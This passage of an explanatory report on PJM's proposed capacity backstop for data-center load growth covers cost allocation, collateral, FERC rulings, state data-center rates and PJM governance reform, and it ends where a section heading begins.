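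In PJM's examples, if Old Dominion's area documented 122 MW of new supply, its share of the target would fall from 129 MW to about 30 MW. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative, also in Virginia, could avoid the charge completely by documenting 633 MW. Each arrangement would also slightly reduce what everyone else owed, because PJM would subtract more from the total target than from the area's own share.

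One weakness of the July formula was that it relied on a single forecast, and PJM would have kept each area's share the same for all 15 years. If half the data centers expected in AEP Ohio's area never opened, the area would still owe 22.4% of the cost until 2043.

The second weakness was that PJM measured growth from the demand it had forecast for 2026, whether or not that demand appeared. If a utility expected a 300 MW data center to open by the summer of 2026 but it opened a year late, PJM would have treated it as existing demand. The data center would not have added to the area's share, even though it would still have needed capacity in 2028.

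### How much collateral is enough?

A load-serving entity that signs up for 15 years of charges might go bankrupt before it finishes paying. Under the July plan, the other companies paying for the backstop would have had to cover the payments it missed. PJM therefore wanted $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt of a company's obligation, as cash or a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay).

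The collateral for a 100 MW obligation would be $150 million. PJM put the payments on that obligation at $20.3 million a year, so the collateral would cover more than seven years of payments. It would stay at $150 million until 2036/2037, when the remaining payments would be less than that.

However, PJM's example uses the full contract price of $555 per megawatt-day, while a load-serving entity would pay only the difference between the contract and market prices through the backstop charge. If the market price stayed at $325, the charge on 100 MW would be about $8.4 million a year, or $126 million over 15 years, so the company would have to post more collateral than it was likely to owe.

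PJM had some reason to ask for a margin, because capacity prices could fall. At a market price of $175, the same company would owe about $208 million over 15 years. But if banks charged 1% a year for letters of credit, the $10.25 billion in total collateral shown in the table would cost about $102 million annually. That would add nearly 18% to the $573 million backstop charge at a market price of $325, and load-serving entities would probably pass the cost on to their customers.

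The requirement would be especially hard on small suppliers in states where customers can choose who sells them power. A data center might sign with a supplier for only two or three years. Each time it switched, the new supplier would have to post collateral before PJM released the old supplier. A small supplier might not be able to borrow enough to take the customer.

PJM's October filing includes a lower collateral rate that applies to every load-serving entity, and new payment terms. PJM Inside Lines says this balances protecting members from defaults with giving companies more flexibility. Howland reported that ICF, a consulting firm, thought the revised plan reduced the risks for utilities. The smaller collateral requirement is one likely reason, but it leaves other members with a larger loss if a company defaults, unless the new payment terms make up the difference.

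### Who pays when a company leaves PJM?

A utility could also avoid the charge by taking its transmission lines out of PJM. Pennsylvania's governor had threatened to withdraw his state, which would mean moving its utilities' lines to another grid operator or a new one.

In July, PJM proposed that a departing transmission owner pay everything its area still owed for the backstop before leaving. PJM would use the money to reduce charges on large customers who stayed. PJM cited a 2008 FERC decision that a transmission owner leaving PJM must pay for the capacity PJM had acquired for its customers.

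If PPL left with ten years remaining, and PJM had bought its full target at $555, the area's remaining share would be worth about $1.7 billion.

PJM had a separate rule for areas with more backstop plants than they needed. The departing owner would have to pay to keep those plants in PJM's market, if PJM wanted them and it was technically possible. Otherwise, the owner would have to pay off the plants' contracts or take them over. PJM argued that developers had built and financed the plants expecting a 15-year commitment.

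Both rules protected the companies that stayed. But in much of PJM, one company owns the lines and others sell customers their power, so a transmission owner could have to pay off charges that belonged to independent suppliers and then try to get the money back. PJM noted that nothing would prevent the owner from seeking to recover it from large customers.

Accounts differ on which companies the exit rules cover. Troutman Energy Report says FERC's hearing concerned transmission owners, which matches the rule PJM filed in July. PJM Inside Lines describes the October version as a rule for load-serving entities, which would remain responsible for their charges until the commitment ends. The most likely explanation is that PJM moved the obligation from transmission owners to load-serving entities, which were already paying for the backstop.

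It is more logical for power suppliers to owe the payment than transmission owners, but PJM may find it harder to collect from them. A transmission owner has lines and regulated income, while a power supplier might have little beyond its contracts with customers. Collateral therefore matters more under the new rule, but PJM has proposed to reduce it.

### FERC rejects the companion plan

On October 9, while PJM was revising the backstop, FERC ruled on PJM's other proposals for large customers. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry to track them. It rejected the Interim Resource Adequacy Service, a plan for customers whose new demand did not yet have enough capacity behind it, and the related rules for customers who brought their own capacity. FERC found that these proposals either appeared to fall outside its jurisdiction or had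 not met the legal standard. Commissioner David Rosner wrote a concurrence.

The decision helps the backstop because PJM needs a consistent definition of a large load before it can allocate the cost according to large-load growth. But it also weakens the case for signing private contracts. Data centers that bring no capacity face no approved plan for cutting their power during shortages, so their owners have less to lose by waiting to see what PJM buys.

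### The new way to divide the cost

PJM discussed its revised backstop with members at a special meeting on October 22 and filed it a week later. The new formula still charges the areas where large customers are growing, but it changes how PJM measures that growth. PJM Inside Lines says PJM will measure it from the actual summer peak in 2026, instead of a forecast, to the forecast for 2028/2029. Electric distributors must tell PJM how much large-load growth is firm before bidding opens.

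This invented example shows how the two formulas might divide the same cost between two zones. By autumn 2026, Zone A's utility has dropped 600 MW of doubtful projects from its forecast. Zone B's utility still expects 1,500 MW of large loads in 2028, but some of the zone's data centers opened late, so 2026 demand was below its forecast.

| | Zone A | Zone B |
|---|---|---|
| **July formula** | | |
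| Large-load demand forecast for 2026 (MW) | 1,000 | 500 |
| Large-load demand forecast for 2028 (MW) | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Growth (MW) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of cost | 50% | 50% |
| **October formula** | | |
| Actual large-load demand at the 2026 peak (MW) | 1,000 | 300 |
| Firm forecast for 2028/2029 (MW) | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Growth (MW) | 400 | 1,200 |
| Share of cost | 25% | 75% |

If the backstop charge is $100 million a year, Zone A's bill falls from $50 million to $25 million and Zone B's rises from $50 million to $75 million. The October result is fairer because Zone A stops paying for projects its utility no longer expects, and Zone B pays for the late data centers that the July formula would have missed.

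The new formula gives utilities a reason to report less growth, because doing so will reduce their area's share. They made the earlier forecast before they knew it would determine their bills. A utility could now label a likely project as uncertain, and if many did so, PJM would buy too little capacity. PJM will need to check the figures closely, and the new registry may help.

The formula also does not guarantee that large new users will pay for the generation they need, which the Department of Energy had urged on October 8. PJM can assign the charge to the right zone and load-serving entity, but passing it on to particular customers is mostly up to the states.

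### Fewer ways to opt out

The October filing removes an exemption for certain municipal utilities and cooperatives. Under the July plan, these distributors could opt out if the state did not regulate their rates and they could not pass the backstop charge to the large customers responsible. They also needed written support from the governor, their own regulator and the customers concerned.

This exemption would not have raised anyone else's bill, because PJM would have subtracted the exempt customers' demand from the target, but it would have created a reliability problem. If distributors had opted out with 1,000 MW of new demand, PJM would have bought about 940 MW less capacity while the data centers kept using power. The new rule closes that gap but exposes smaller utilities to charges they had told PJM they might be unable to pass on.

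The other exemption still applies to areas with programs, written into state law, that reduce electricity use at times of peak demand, but these areas must now submit a plan covering at least five years.

PJM also exempted projects already in its connection studies from the backstop's separate requirements to prove control of their site. Bidders will have more time to correct mistakes, including after the bidding window closes. In July, they had five days to fix a problem and had to finish before the window closed.

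### A March auction

The new schedule is about five months later than the old one.

| Step | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding opens | September 30, 2026 | March 1, 2027 |
| Bidding closes | October 21, 2026 | March 28, 2027 |
| PJM sets the final target | November 18, 2026 | April 28, 2027 |
| PJM announces the winners | December 2, 2026 | May 10, 2027 |

Filing again caused PJM little delay, because the suspension would have kept it from using the July rules until about March 1 anyway. If FERC accepts the new filing by December 28, companies will have two months to prepare their bids. If FERC suspends the new filing too, it could delay the new rules until late May, after the date when PJM plans to announce the winners. If FERC rejects the filing, PJM will still have the July plan, but the three disputed rules will remain unresolved.

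The delay also means that PJM's base auction for 2029/2030 will now come before the backstop. In July, PJM planned to announce the backstop winners a week before opening the base auction on December 9. Under the July rules, a project that had sold capacity in a base auction could not compete in the backstop. If PJM keeps that rule, a developer who wins in December will get one year of capacity payments at no more than about $325 and lose the chance of a 15-year contract at a higher price. Some developers may therefore stay out of the December auction or ask for a price that PJM is unlikely to accept.

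Waiting also has advantages. It gives data centers and power producers more time to negotiate private contracts, which the staff had wanted from the start, and it lets PJM use newer forecasts. Those forecasts may have changed the size of the purchase more than anything FERC ordered.

### Why the target may fall to 630 MW

PJM based its target on the shortfall in July's base auction. The capacity it bought in that auction has not changed, but the reliability requirement depends on expected demand. PJM said in October that it would recalculate the shortfall with updated information.

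The Jefferies estimate of 630 MW, which Howland reported a few days later, reflects utilities' lower forecasts of demand from large customers. Each megawatt of lower peak demand reduces the requirement by about 0.94 MW of unforced capacity. If lower forecasts explain the whole change, utilities removed about 6,600 MW of expected demand. That is about a third of the 19,557 MW of large-customer demand that the 2026 forecast included for summer 2028 in the areas paying for the backstop.

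Such a large reduction suggests that the earlier forecast contained many uncertain or duplicate projects, as the White House and the governors had suspected. It could also mean that data centers are running late and will need the capacity in 2029 or 2030 instead. Utilities may also have become more cautious after learning that a high forecast could bring a 15-year bill. PJM would be right to buy less if the projects were never real, but if they are only late, a smaller purchase may leave it short again in a later auction.

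The lower target would greatly reduce the cost.

| | Target of 6,831 MW | Target of 630 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Plants' maximum guaranteed income ($ million a year) | 1,384 | 128 |
| Backstop charge at a market price of $325 ($ million a year) | 573 | 53 |
| Maximum guaranteed income over 15 years ($ billion) | 20.8 | 1.9 |

It would also limit how much developers could build. At PJM's 77% rating for its reference plant, 630 MW of unforced capacity equals about 820 MW of installed capacity. At Jefferies' earlier figure of about $2 billion per gigawatt, the purchase would support roughly $1.6 billion of construction, compared with the $15 billion federal officials discussed in January.

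The July rules would require PJM to accept or reject each project as a whole, so a 1,000 MW gas plant would be too big for a target of 630 MW. Batteries, upgrades to existing plants and agreements to cut demand would fit more easily.

PJM will still subtract qualifying private contracts from the target, and the companies it is helping to negotiate have until the spring to sign them. If they arrange 630 MW of new capacity by then and Jefferies' estimate is right, PJM will not need to award any 15-year contracts.

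## Who decides whether data centers pay?

FERC can make a utility pay for the backstop, but it usually takes a state regulator or a private contract to make a data center pay the utility back. The governors promised in January to arrange that repayment. Ohio and Virginia have had special terms for data centers since 2025, but these were approved before the Statement and without the backstop in mind. In October 2026, FERC enforced the same boundary between federal and state authority when it rejected PJM's plan to cut power to new data centers first during shortages.

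### From PJM's charge to a customer's bill

A dollar of backstop cost passes through several hands before it reaches a customer, and FERC's control weakens along the way.

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| PJM divides the charge among utility areas | PJM proposes the formula and FERC accepts or rejects it |
| The area's electric distributor assigns megawatts to each load-serving entity | The distributor, under PJM's rules |
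| A regulated utility recovers its share from customers | The state commission |
| A competitive supplier recovers its share | The supplier's contracts with its customers |
| A city-owned utility or cooperative recovers its share | Often its own council or board |

Suppose PJM charges a regulated utility $20 million a year. Data centers use 25% of the utility's power, households use 40%, and other businesses use the rest. The state commission could spread the charge among customers in proportion to their electricity use or assign it all to the data centers.

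| Customers | Charge spread by use ($ million) | Charge assigned to data centers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 5 | 20 |
| Households | 8 | 0 |
| Other businesses | 7 | 0 |

PJM receives $20 million and FERC's approval of the wholesale charge is valid either way. FERC acknowledged this limit in its December 2025 order on data centers built beside power plants, which left the terms of retail sales and the design of retail rates to the states, according to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

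States have less freedom over the total that utilities recover. In *Nantahala Power & Light v. Thornburg* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot make a utility absorb wholesale costs that FERC has approved. A state commission that wanted to protect households from the backstop's costs would therefore have to charge someone else, because it could not make the utility bear them.

Retail competition shifts the decision from state regulators to suppliers and data centers. In Ohio, Pennsylvania, Maryland, New Jersey and Illinois, a data center can buy electricity from a competitive supplier at a negotiated price. The state licenses the supplier but does not set that price. A supplier facing a backstop charge will normally try to pass it on to the data center, but a fixed-price contract signed before the auction might not allow it.

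Competition can also protect households, because a supplier that serves only data centers has no households to bill. This works only if the distributor assigns the charge to the right supplier. That assignment may therefore matter more in these states than any data center rate.

### What can a governor do?

The "available authorities" that the governors promised to use give them indirect influence over rates. A governor can propose and sign laws, choose some regulators and send state agencies to argue in rate cases, but generally cannot order a commission to approve a particular rate, because commissioners must base their decisions on the evidence and courts can overturn decisions that are not based on it.

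Virginia's governor has the least influence because the legislature elects the three judges of the State Corporation Commission, which sets Dominion's rates. In the other five states, the governor appoints the commissioners with the state senate's consent. Ohio's governor must also choose from a list drawn up by a nominating council. Commissioners in these five states serve fixed, staggered terms, so a new governor can spend years working with a predecessor's appointees.

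The promise also depends on who holds office, because the signatures of Virginia's Glenn Youngkin and Ohio's Mike DeWine do not bind their successors. Youngkin signed just before his term ended, and term limits require DeWine to leave office in January 2027, before PJM plans to open bidding.

A rate written for Dominion's customers also does not protect customers of city-owned utilities and cooperatives. Under PJM's July formula, Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, not Dominion, had the largest share of the backstop in Virginia.

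### Ohio and Virginia set minimum payments

Ohio acted first. AEP Ohio, the utility with the largest share of the backstop under the July formula, had stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because its transmission lines were running out of capacity. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered it to adopt a separate rate for new data centers. That November, Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved a new rate class for Dominion's largest customers, which takes effect in January 2027.

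| | AEP Ohio | Dominion in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New data centers above 25 MW | Large users of 25 MW or more |
| Contract | Up to 12 years, including up to four years to reach full demand | 14 years |
| Minimum payment for power lines | 85% of contracted demand | 85% of contracted demand |
| Minimum payment for generation | None | 60% of contracted demand |

The minimum payments apply even if a data center uses much less power than it reserved. If a company reserves 100 MW from Dominion and uses 40 MW, it must pay for at least 85 MW of transmission and distribution and 60 MW of generation. Under the older arrangement, other customers could have had to pay much of the cost of serving the unused 60 MW.

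Both utilities also require financial security. AEP Ohio requires customers to show that they can meet their obligations, may require collateral from those with weaker finances, and charges an exit fee to customers that cancel. Dominion's terms also include collateral. Without such security, a utility might collect little of the minimum charge if a developer signed through a subsidiary with few assets and that subsidiary went bankrupt.

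The Ohio rate seems to have discouraged speculative projects. AEP Ohio's pipeline of data center requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after the commission's order. The drop supports the governors' suspicion that many requests were never firm, although some developers may have moved real projects elsewhere. The order covered only AEP Ohio. FERC noted in June 2026 that AES Ohio, a separate utility, expected more than 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak.

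Neither rate is a good match for the backstop. AEP Ohio delivers power but does not generate it, so its minimum payment covers the lines. Whether an Ohio data center keeps paying for backstop capacity after it shuts down will depend mainly on its contract with its supplier.

At a market price of $325, the backstop charge for a 100 MW data center would be about $8.4 million a year. If the Virginia commission included that charge in Dominion's generation rate and the data center closed, the 60% minimum would recover about $5 million. Other customers could owe the remaining $3.4 million unless Dominion found a new customer for the capacity. Virginia also lets very large customers buy from competitive suppliers, and a data center that did so would not owe Dominion for generation.

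The contracts may also end before PJM's backstop payments, which could run until May 2043. A 12-year Ohio contract starting in January 2028 would expire more than three years before the payments end, and a 14-year Virginia contract would expire 17 months before they end. A state that wants data centers to cover the whole cost needs a separate backstop charge that lasts as long as PJM's payments.

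### Four states with less settled rules

Maryland's legislature passed a law in 2025 requiring investor-owned utilities to propose separate rates for very large customers by September 1, 2026. The law originally applied to customers with at least 100 MW of steady demand, so a developer could stay below the threshold by building several smaller sites. The Public Service Commission must approve the rates before they take effect.

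In November 2025, Pennsylvania's Public Utility Commission proposed a model rate that would require minimum payments and collateral from customers of 50 MW or more. The model is guidance to help utilities write similar rules, and each utility needs its own approved rate before it can charge customers on those terms. Data centers in Pennsylvania can still choose who supplies their power.

New Jersey lawmakers took up proposals in 2025 to examine how data centers affect other customers' bills and whether data centers need a separate rate. In February 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker proposed a two-year pause in tax incentives for new data centers. The pause might slow construction, but it would not change how utilities divide the cost of power among customers, including any data centers that are still built.

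By August 2026, 38 data center companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 23 governors had signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies promise to pay for the generation they need, according to a PJM filing (2026). A company that signed will find it harder to argue against a state rate that requires the same thing. But the pledge cannot replace such a rate, because utilities cannot bill companies under it.

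### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

In its August 13 filing, PJM proposed another way to make data centers responsible for their demand, called the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. Data centers could connect without bringing new capacity, but they would lose power before other customers if supplies ran short.

The plan applied to large customers that opened, and large expansions that occurred, after June 1, 2027. A company could protect itself from cuts by contracting for new capacity, and it would get credit for capacity that PJM assigned to it through the backstop. Before adjustments for reliability, a 500 MW data center with 300 MW of its own new supply and 50 MW from the backstop would have 150 MW exposed to cuts.

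PJM required that new supply to add unforced capacity to the system. It would not count the supply for any year before the supply had sold capacity in one of PJM's auctions, so a developer could not avoid cuts just by announcing a power plant.

In an emergency, PJM would tell the distributor in each affected area how many megawatts to cut. Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* explains that states and distributors would then decide how to divide the cuts among customers. A data center could use less power or switch to backup generators, according to PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026).

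The timing of the cuts was the controversial part. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reported that PJM would cut power to data centers without enough new capacity before it called on customers who are paid to reduce their demand in the run-up to an emergency. PJM would also pay for the data centers' reductions, but distributors and states would have to work out how to get the money to them.

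PJM believed this respected the states' role. It described the service as a condition on using the transmission system, which FERC regulates, and said it would tell distributors how much demand to cut but not which customers to interrupt. It compared the plan with a service in the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central United States. There, utilities can serve large new customers sooner if they accept interruptions until enough generation or transmission is ready.

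### Why FERC rejected it

FERC could accept the large-load definition and registry on October 9 while rejecting the rest, because PJM had agreed in advance that FERC could rule on the parts of its filing separately.

FERC objected that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The conditions under which a utility may interrupt a customer are normally part of retail service, which the states regulate. PJM would have let the states choose which customers to interrupt, but would have limited the choice to large new customers without enough new capacity. A state could not have spread the cuts more widely.

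The Southwest Power Pool's service is a weaker precedent than PJM suggested. A utility there accepts interruptions in return for earlier service. PJM would have imposed interruptions on every large new customer in the covered areas that lacked enough capacity, which looks much more like a rule about retail service.

FERC also thought the plan appeared discriminatory. Two identical 100 MW data centers might open in the same area, one in May 2027 and the other in July, without bringing new capacity. During a shortage, PJM would have cut the July one first, although both put the same strain on the grid.

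PJM argued that large new customers were a separate class because their rapid growth was causing the shortage. It also said they could avoid cuts by bringing capacity, and that the service would apply only in years when their demand left the region short. These are reasonable grounds for treating data centers differently from households, but less convincing ones for treating two data centers differently based on when they opened, though any rule for new customers needs a cutoff date.

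Commissioner David Rosner's concurrence supported the outcome, so it did not keep any rejected part of the plan alive.

SEJ's news digest *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) said the issue was left "largely in the hands of states". PJM currently has few other federal tools. In March, FERC rejected a complaint from the market monitor, which had sought a ruling that PJM could refuse service to large loads it could not reliably supply. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), FERC found that the monitor had not shown that PJM's rules were unlawful without that power.

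States can still act on their own. PJM's existing rules let distributors submit plans for reducing demand, so a state commission could approve a cheaper or faster connection for data centers that agreed to have their power cut first. PJM said in August that it expected to help develop model retail rates for states to consider. But if only some states adopted them, data centers elsewhere would benefit from the extra reliability without giving anything up.

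The ruling also affects ordinary capacity prices. According to PJM's fact sheet *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), the same proposal included the board's plan for auctions from 2029/2030 to exclude large new customers that lack their own supply. FERC accepted only the definition and registry, so PJM apparently must keep counting those customers' demand, which raises the price for everyone. Households can therefore pay more for capacity because of data centers even if their state charges data centers for the backstop.

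### Who pays for the lines?

Data centers also need new transmission lines, which FERC regulates more directly. In the section 206 case it opened on June 18, 2026, docket EL26-67, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that:

- has a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site;
- connects to the grid at more than 69 kilovolts;
- does not share its connection with a power plant.

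FERC told PJM and its transmission owners to defend or fix the lack of rules in four areas: applications and studies for large loads, protection against shifting the cost of grid upgrades, service for customers willing to limit their use, and terms for power plants near large loads.

FERC favored a standard agreement between PJM, the transmission owner and the company taking transmission service for the data center to address cost shifting. The law firm White & Case says such agreements could include minimum payments and financial security. Suppose a utility spends $60 million on upgrades for a data center, expecting to recover the money as the site uses power. If the site uses half as much as planned, other customers could have to pay the remaining $30 million. A minimum payment would cover that gap, and crediting it against the transmission owner's allowed revenue would stop the owner from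 collecting the same money twice.

FERC addressed the company taking transmission service, which is usually a utility or another supplier, so the data center itself might not sign the agreement. PJM's tariff lets a retail customer take the service directly if a state requires the utility to offer it or the transmission owner offers it voluntarily. A state could therefore bring data centers within FERC's reach, but FERC did not try to do so itself.

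Consumer advocates from five states argued that the order did not address how PJM divides the cost of network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). They had a point, because an agreement with one data center protects other customers if the data center uses less power than promised, but the agreement does not necessarily change the formula that spreads the cost of a large regional line across many utilities.

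FERC took a firmer position the same day on customers with their own generators. PJM's rules had let customers subtract any amount of on-site generation from their demand when calculating transmission charges. A site using 200 MW could produce 150 MW itself and pay for only 50 MW, while still relying on the grid if its generator failed. The law firm Blank Rome (2026) reported that FERC accepted a 50 MW threshold for limiting this practice, not counting backup generators. FERC conceded that some customers would pay more but thought the old rules risked shifting costs onto others.

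FERC meant its large-load order to leave existing deals in place. It asked for time to finish nearly complete agreements and said that any reforms should apply in the future. That is fair to developers who relied on the old rules, but the new protections will not cover some of the data centers behind the current shortage.

### PJM's reply in November

FERC also gave PJM 30 days to explain how it would secure enough generation for large loads. In its July 20 report, PJM (2026) pointed mainly to the backstop and the plan for cutting power during shortages. By mid-October, FERC had suspended the backstop and rejected the plan.

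Commissioner David LaCerte warned in June that FERC would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to fix their rules, which he called "a statement of duty" and not a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) described the orders as stopping short of what the Trump administration wanted but keeping the operators on a "short leash".

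PJM's answer was to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, Howland (2026) reported on November 17 in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Some other grid operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs.

A joint study could reduce the new equipment needed. If a 500 MW data center and a 400 MW power plant apply to connect at the same substation, separate studies might lead to lines able to bring in 500 MW and carry away 400 MW. When both are running, the site needs only 100 MW from the rest of the grid. PJM still has to plan for the power plant breaking down, which would reduce the saving unless the data center agreed to cut its use whenever the plant stopped.

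The proposal could also help a data center find a nearby plant to support, which would make private contracts easier to arrange. But a faster study would still leave open who pays for the plant and for any lines the two projects still need. FERC can use transmission rates to largely settle who pays for the lines. Data centers will pay for the plant if they sign contracts to do so or if their states require it.

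## Can FERC change how PJM is governed?

FERC can probably change some of the rules on who files PJM's proposals and who nominates its board, but it cannot replace the board. In July 2026, FERC's chairman gave PJM, its members and the states until the end of September to agree on reforms. On September 30, the members approved a package that kept most of their powers, and state officials called it unsatisfactory.

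### From one auction to control of PJM

PJM's existing rules let the board file the backstop, and in July the board overrode the design that PJM's members had endorsed. Critics objected that this had taken six months and a public scolding from FERC's chairman. They thought the board was too wary of the companies that elect it.

The board had reason to be wary because PJM's members had voted out two board members in 2025, including the chair, Mark Takahashi. Nine governors then complained of an "unprecedented crisis of confidence" and asked for states to lead the search for replacements, according to Energy Central's *Governors seek more influence over PJM amid 'crisis of confidence'*. That September, former FERC chairman Mark Christie praised PJM's staff but blamed "a flawed governance structure" for its troubles, in remarks published in Bacon's Rebellion's *PJM Technical Conference* (2025).

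The argument was older than the White House proposal, but two auctions that fell short made it harder to ignore. An aide to Pennsylvania's governor told S&P Global that states could not be expected to choose among PJM's market reform ideas without a role in how PJM worked. American Electric Power (AEP), which owns AEP Ohio, said in the spring of 2026 that it might leave PJM.

RTOGov (2026), a group of academics who study grid operators, argued to FERC that PJM's governance suited an organization that was supposed to be "largely technocratic and administrative". PJM now runs large markets and plans transmission, so its rules affect state energy policy and household bills.

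### The conference of July 23

All five commissioners attended FERC's conference on PJM's governance. Chairman Laura Swett said PJM faced "a grave legitimacy crisis", Utility Dive reported. She warned that FERC would use "the full extent of our legal authority" to impose its own reforms if stakeholders had not agreed on credible ones, at least in principle, by the end of September (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton (2026), in *FERC warns PJM’s power market players against inaction*).

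The Trump administration backed her. Peter Lake of the National Energy Dominance Council said the White House "will not tolerate continued failure". He pointed to the grid operators in Texas and the Midwest, where companies have "a voice but not a veto". James Danly, the deputy energy secretary, objected that the companies PJM's board oversees also choose the board.

Commissioner David LaCerte wanted a ballot to record every stakeholder's position. A week later, FERC published 20 questions about possible reforms. PJM also surveyed its voting members, and 52 companies replied. Many answered "maybe", and PJM (2026) found consensus on only a few points, such as longer board terms. FERC's mediators began confidential talks on September 1.

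### Should members' votes be advisory?

Members' votes on capacity rules are already advisory. PJM wanted their votes on energy market and transmission planning rules to be advisory too. It cannot change those rules under section 205 without the members' consent, so it proposed to remove them from the Operating Agreement and keep them only in the tariff. It also wanted the right to put its own plan to a vote at every stage, even if members preferred another.

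AEP, state regulators and LaCerte favored advisory votes. PSEG, a New Jersey utility, said it could accept them, although they were not its first choice. RTOGov pointed out that pairs of sectors had repeatedly combined to block measures.

PJM's market monitor thought this was the wrong reform, telling the conference that "speed to a bad decision is not the solution". Other speakers called filing rights a "red herring", since PJM already controls its capacity rules (Phillips, Gulstone and colleagues, 2026, *FERC Holds Conference to Consider Major PJM Governance Reforms*). They were right about the backstop, which PJM could have filed months earlier. The objection is weaker for transmission planning, where members used their veto to stop the board in 2024.

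### How independent is the board?

Three of the board's nine voting seats come up for election each year. PJM's members can punish the board more easily at these elections than by removing someone mid-term, which appears to take a larger majority.

In August, PJM proposed that board members serve single nine-year terms, with one seat open each year. PJM's members would then need five annual elections to replace a majority of the board, compared with two now. AEP and the power producer LS Power preferred terms of about five years.

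The market monitor put more weight on who chooses the board candidates. It wanted to reform the nominating committee and to stop members from voting out the board without input from the states. PJM supported adding state appointees to the eight-person committee but thought the members would have to approve the change.

PJM favored dropping the two-year wait before people who have worked for a member company can join its board, which could make the board less independent. PJM wanted to widen the pool of candidates and argued that its other conflict-of-interest rules were enough. Without the wait, an executive could move straight from a power producer to the board that sets the producer's market rules.

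PJM also offered to explore public sessions in which board members would explain and cast their votes on major decisions. Kent Chandler, a former Kentucky utility regulator, had recommended to FERC open meetings, roll-call votes or written decisions (Chandler (2026), in *R Street Testimony on FERC Technical Conference Regarding PJM Governance*). This reform would be easy to adopt because it would not reduce anyone's power.

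### A way for states to reach FERC

State regulators wanted a way to put proposals before FERC without the burden of proof that comes with a section 206 complaint. Their association, OPSI, asked that PJM or the transmission owners submit the states' proposals on capacity and transmission costs in a form FERC could accept (OPSI 2026).

The usual model is New England's "jump ball", in which FERC receives two proposals and can choose either. Suppose PJM wants a capacity price ceiling of $420 and the states want $325. Under section 205 today, FERC considers only whether PJM's $420 is just and reasonable. With a jump ball, it could accept the states' $325 without first finding the existing ceiling unlawful.

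The Governors' Collaborative, the governors' joint group, supported this approach, according to Latitude Media. State legislators asked for something similar in comments by NCEL (2026), a network of legislators who work on environmental policy. Chandler expected competing filings to be rare because the threat of one would encourage PJM and the states to compromise first.

PJM accepted the idea for capacity, with conditions. Under its August plan, a state proposal would need a supermajority of OPSI and a majority vote of PJM's members, and the board could refuse to file a proposal that endangered reliability. PJM did not offer the same for transmission costs because the transmission owners hold those filing rights.

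PJM also wanted OPSI to represent governors as well as regulators, so that each state would take a single position. Pennsylvania's governor favored a separate panel for policymakers. A single body would be simpler for PJM, but a governor and that state's independent regulators would have to settle their differences before either could act.

### A duty to the public

Joseph Bowring, the market monitor's president, told the conference that PJM's staff should work for the public interest rather than for PJM's members. Delaware's ratepayer advocate, Jameson Tweedie, called a clear public-interest mission the most meaningful reform available. In a letter published by the League of Conservation Voters (LCV, 2026), conservation groups wanted that mission to include affordability.

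PJM told FERC that its governing documents should contain such a duty, but left it out of its list of eight reforms. The words alone might change little, because a power producer can argue that higher prices serve the public by attracting new plants, while a consumer advocate can argue that lower prices do. The duty would matter more if the board had to explain how each decision met it, or if PJM's members could no longer vote out board members for applying it.

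### What the members approved

On September 30, the Members Committee considered three packages, one each from PJM, state consumer advocates and a group of members. Only the members' package passed. The advocacy newsletter Power Play NJ compared the plans in *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator* (2026).

| | PJM, August | PJM, September | Members' package |
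|---|---|---|---|
| Board terms | Nine years, not renewable | Four years, renewable | Four years, renewable |
| States on the nominating committee | Yes, number not specified | Two seats, plus another independent appointee | One seat |
| Support needed for a state capacity proposal | A supermajority of OPSI and a majority vote of PJM's members | A majority of OPSI, including at least eight states with 66% of demand | Two-thirds of PJM's members as well |

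The members also kept their votes binding and extended sector-weighted voting to lower committees. The consumer advocates had wanted members to have no veto over state proposals.

PJM had already retreated on board terms during the mediation. But it had moved toward the states on capacity proposals by dropping the members' vote, which the members then restored with a higher threshold. If two sectors unanimously opposed a state proposal, it could not reach FERC by this route, even if all 13 governors supported it.

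PJM reported the result to FERC the same day and said that OPSI, the governors' group and other state representatives found the package unsatisfactory. State officials objected that members would gain new filing rights over capacity and control a new steering committee, according to a letter quoted in *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM* (Altenburg 2026). Pennsylvania legislator Danielle Friel Otten said members had responded to FERC "by voting themselves veto power over the very decisions at issue".

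It is debatable whether this met Swett's deadline. The members had agreed on a package, but the states had not, and their weak position was one of the main reasons for the talks. The approved term sheet was also an outline, not a formal amendment to the Operating Agreement.

Christie had predicted in July that the stakeholders would fail to agree and that FERC would have to write the reforms. As of November 11, FERC's list of its actions in the case included no order imposing reforms. The latest entry was its August 10 notice of mediation.

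On November 2, the campaign group Consumers for a Better Grid urged FERC to reject the members' package and require a formal role for states (*Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM*, 2026). This was a public appeal, not a section 206 complaint, so FERC did not have to rule on it.

### Why FERC cannot replace the board

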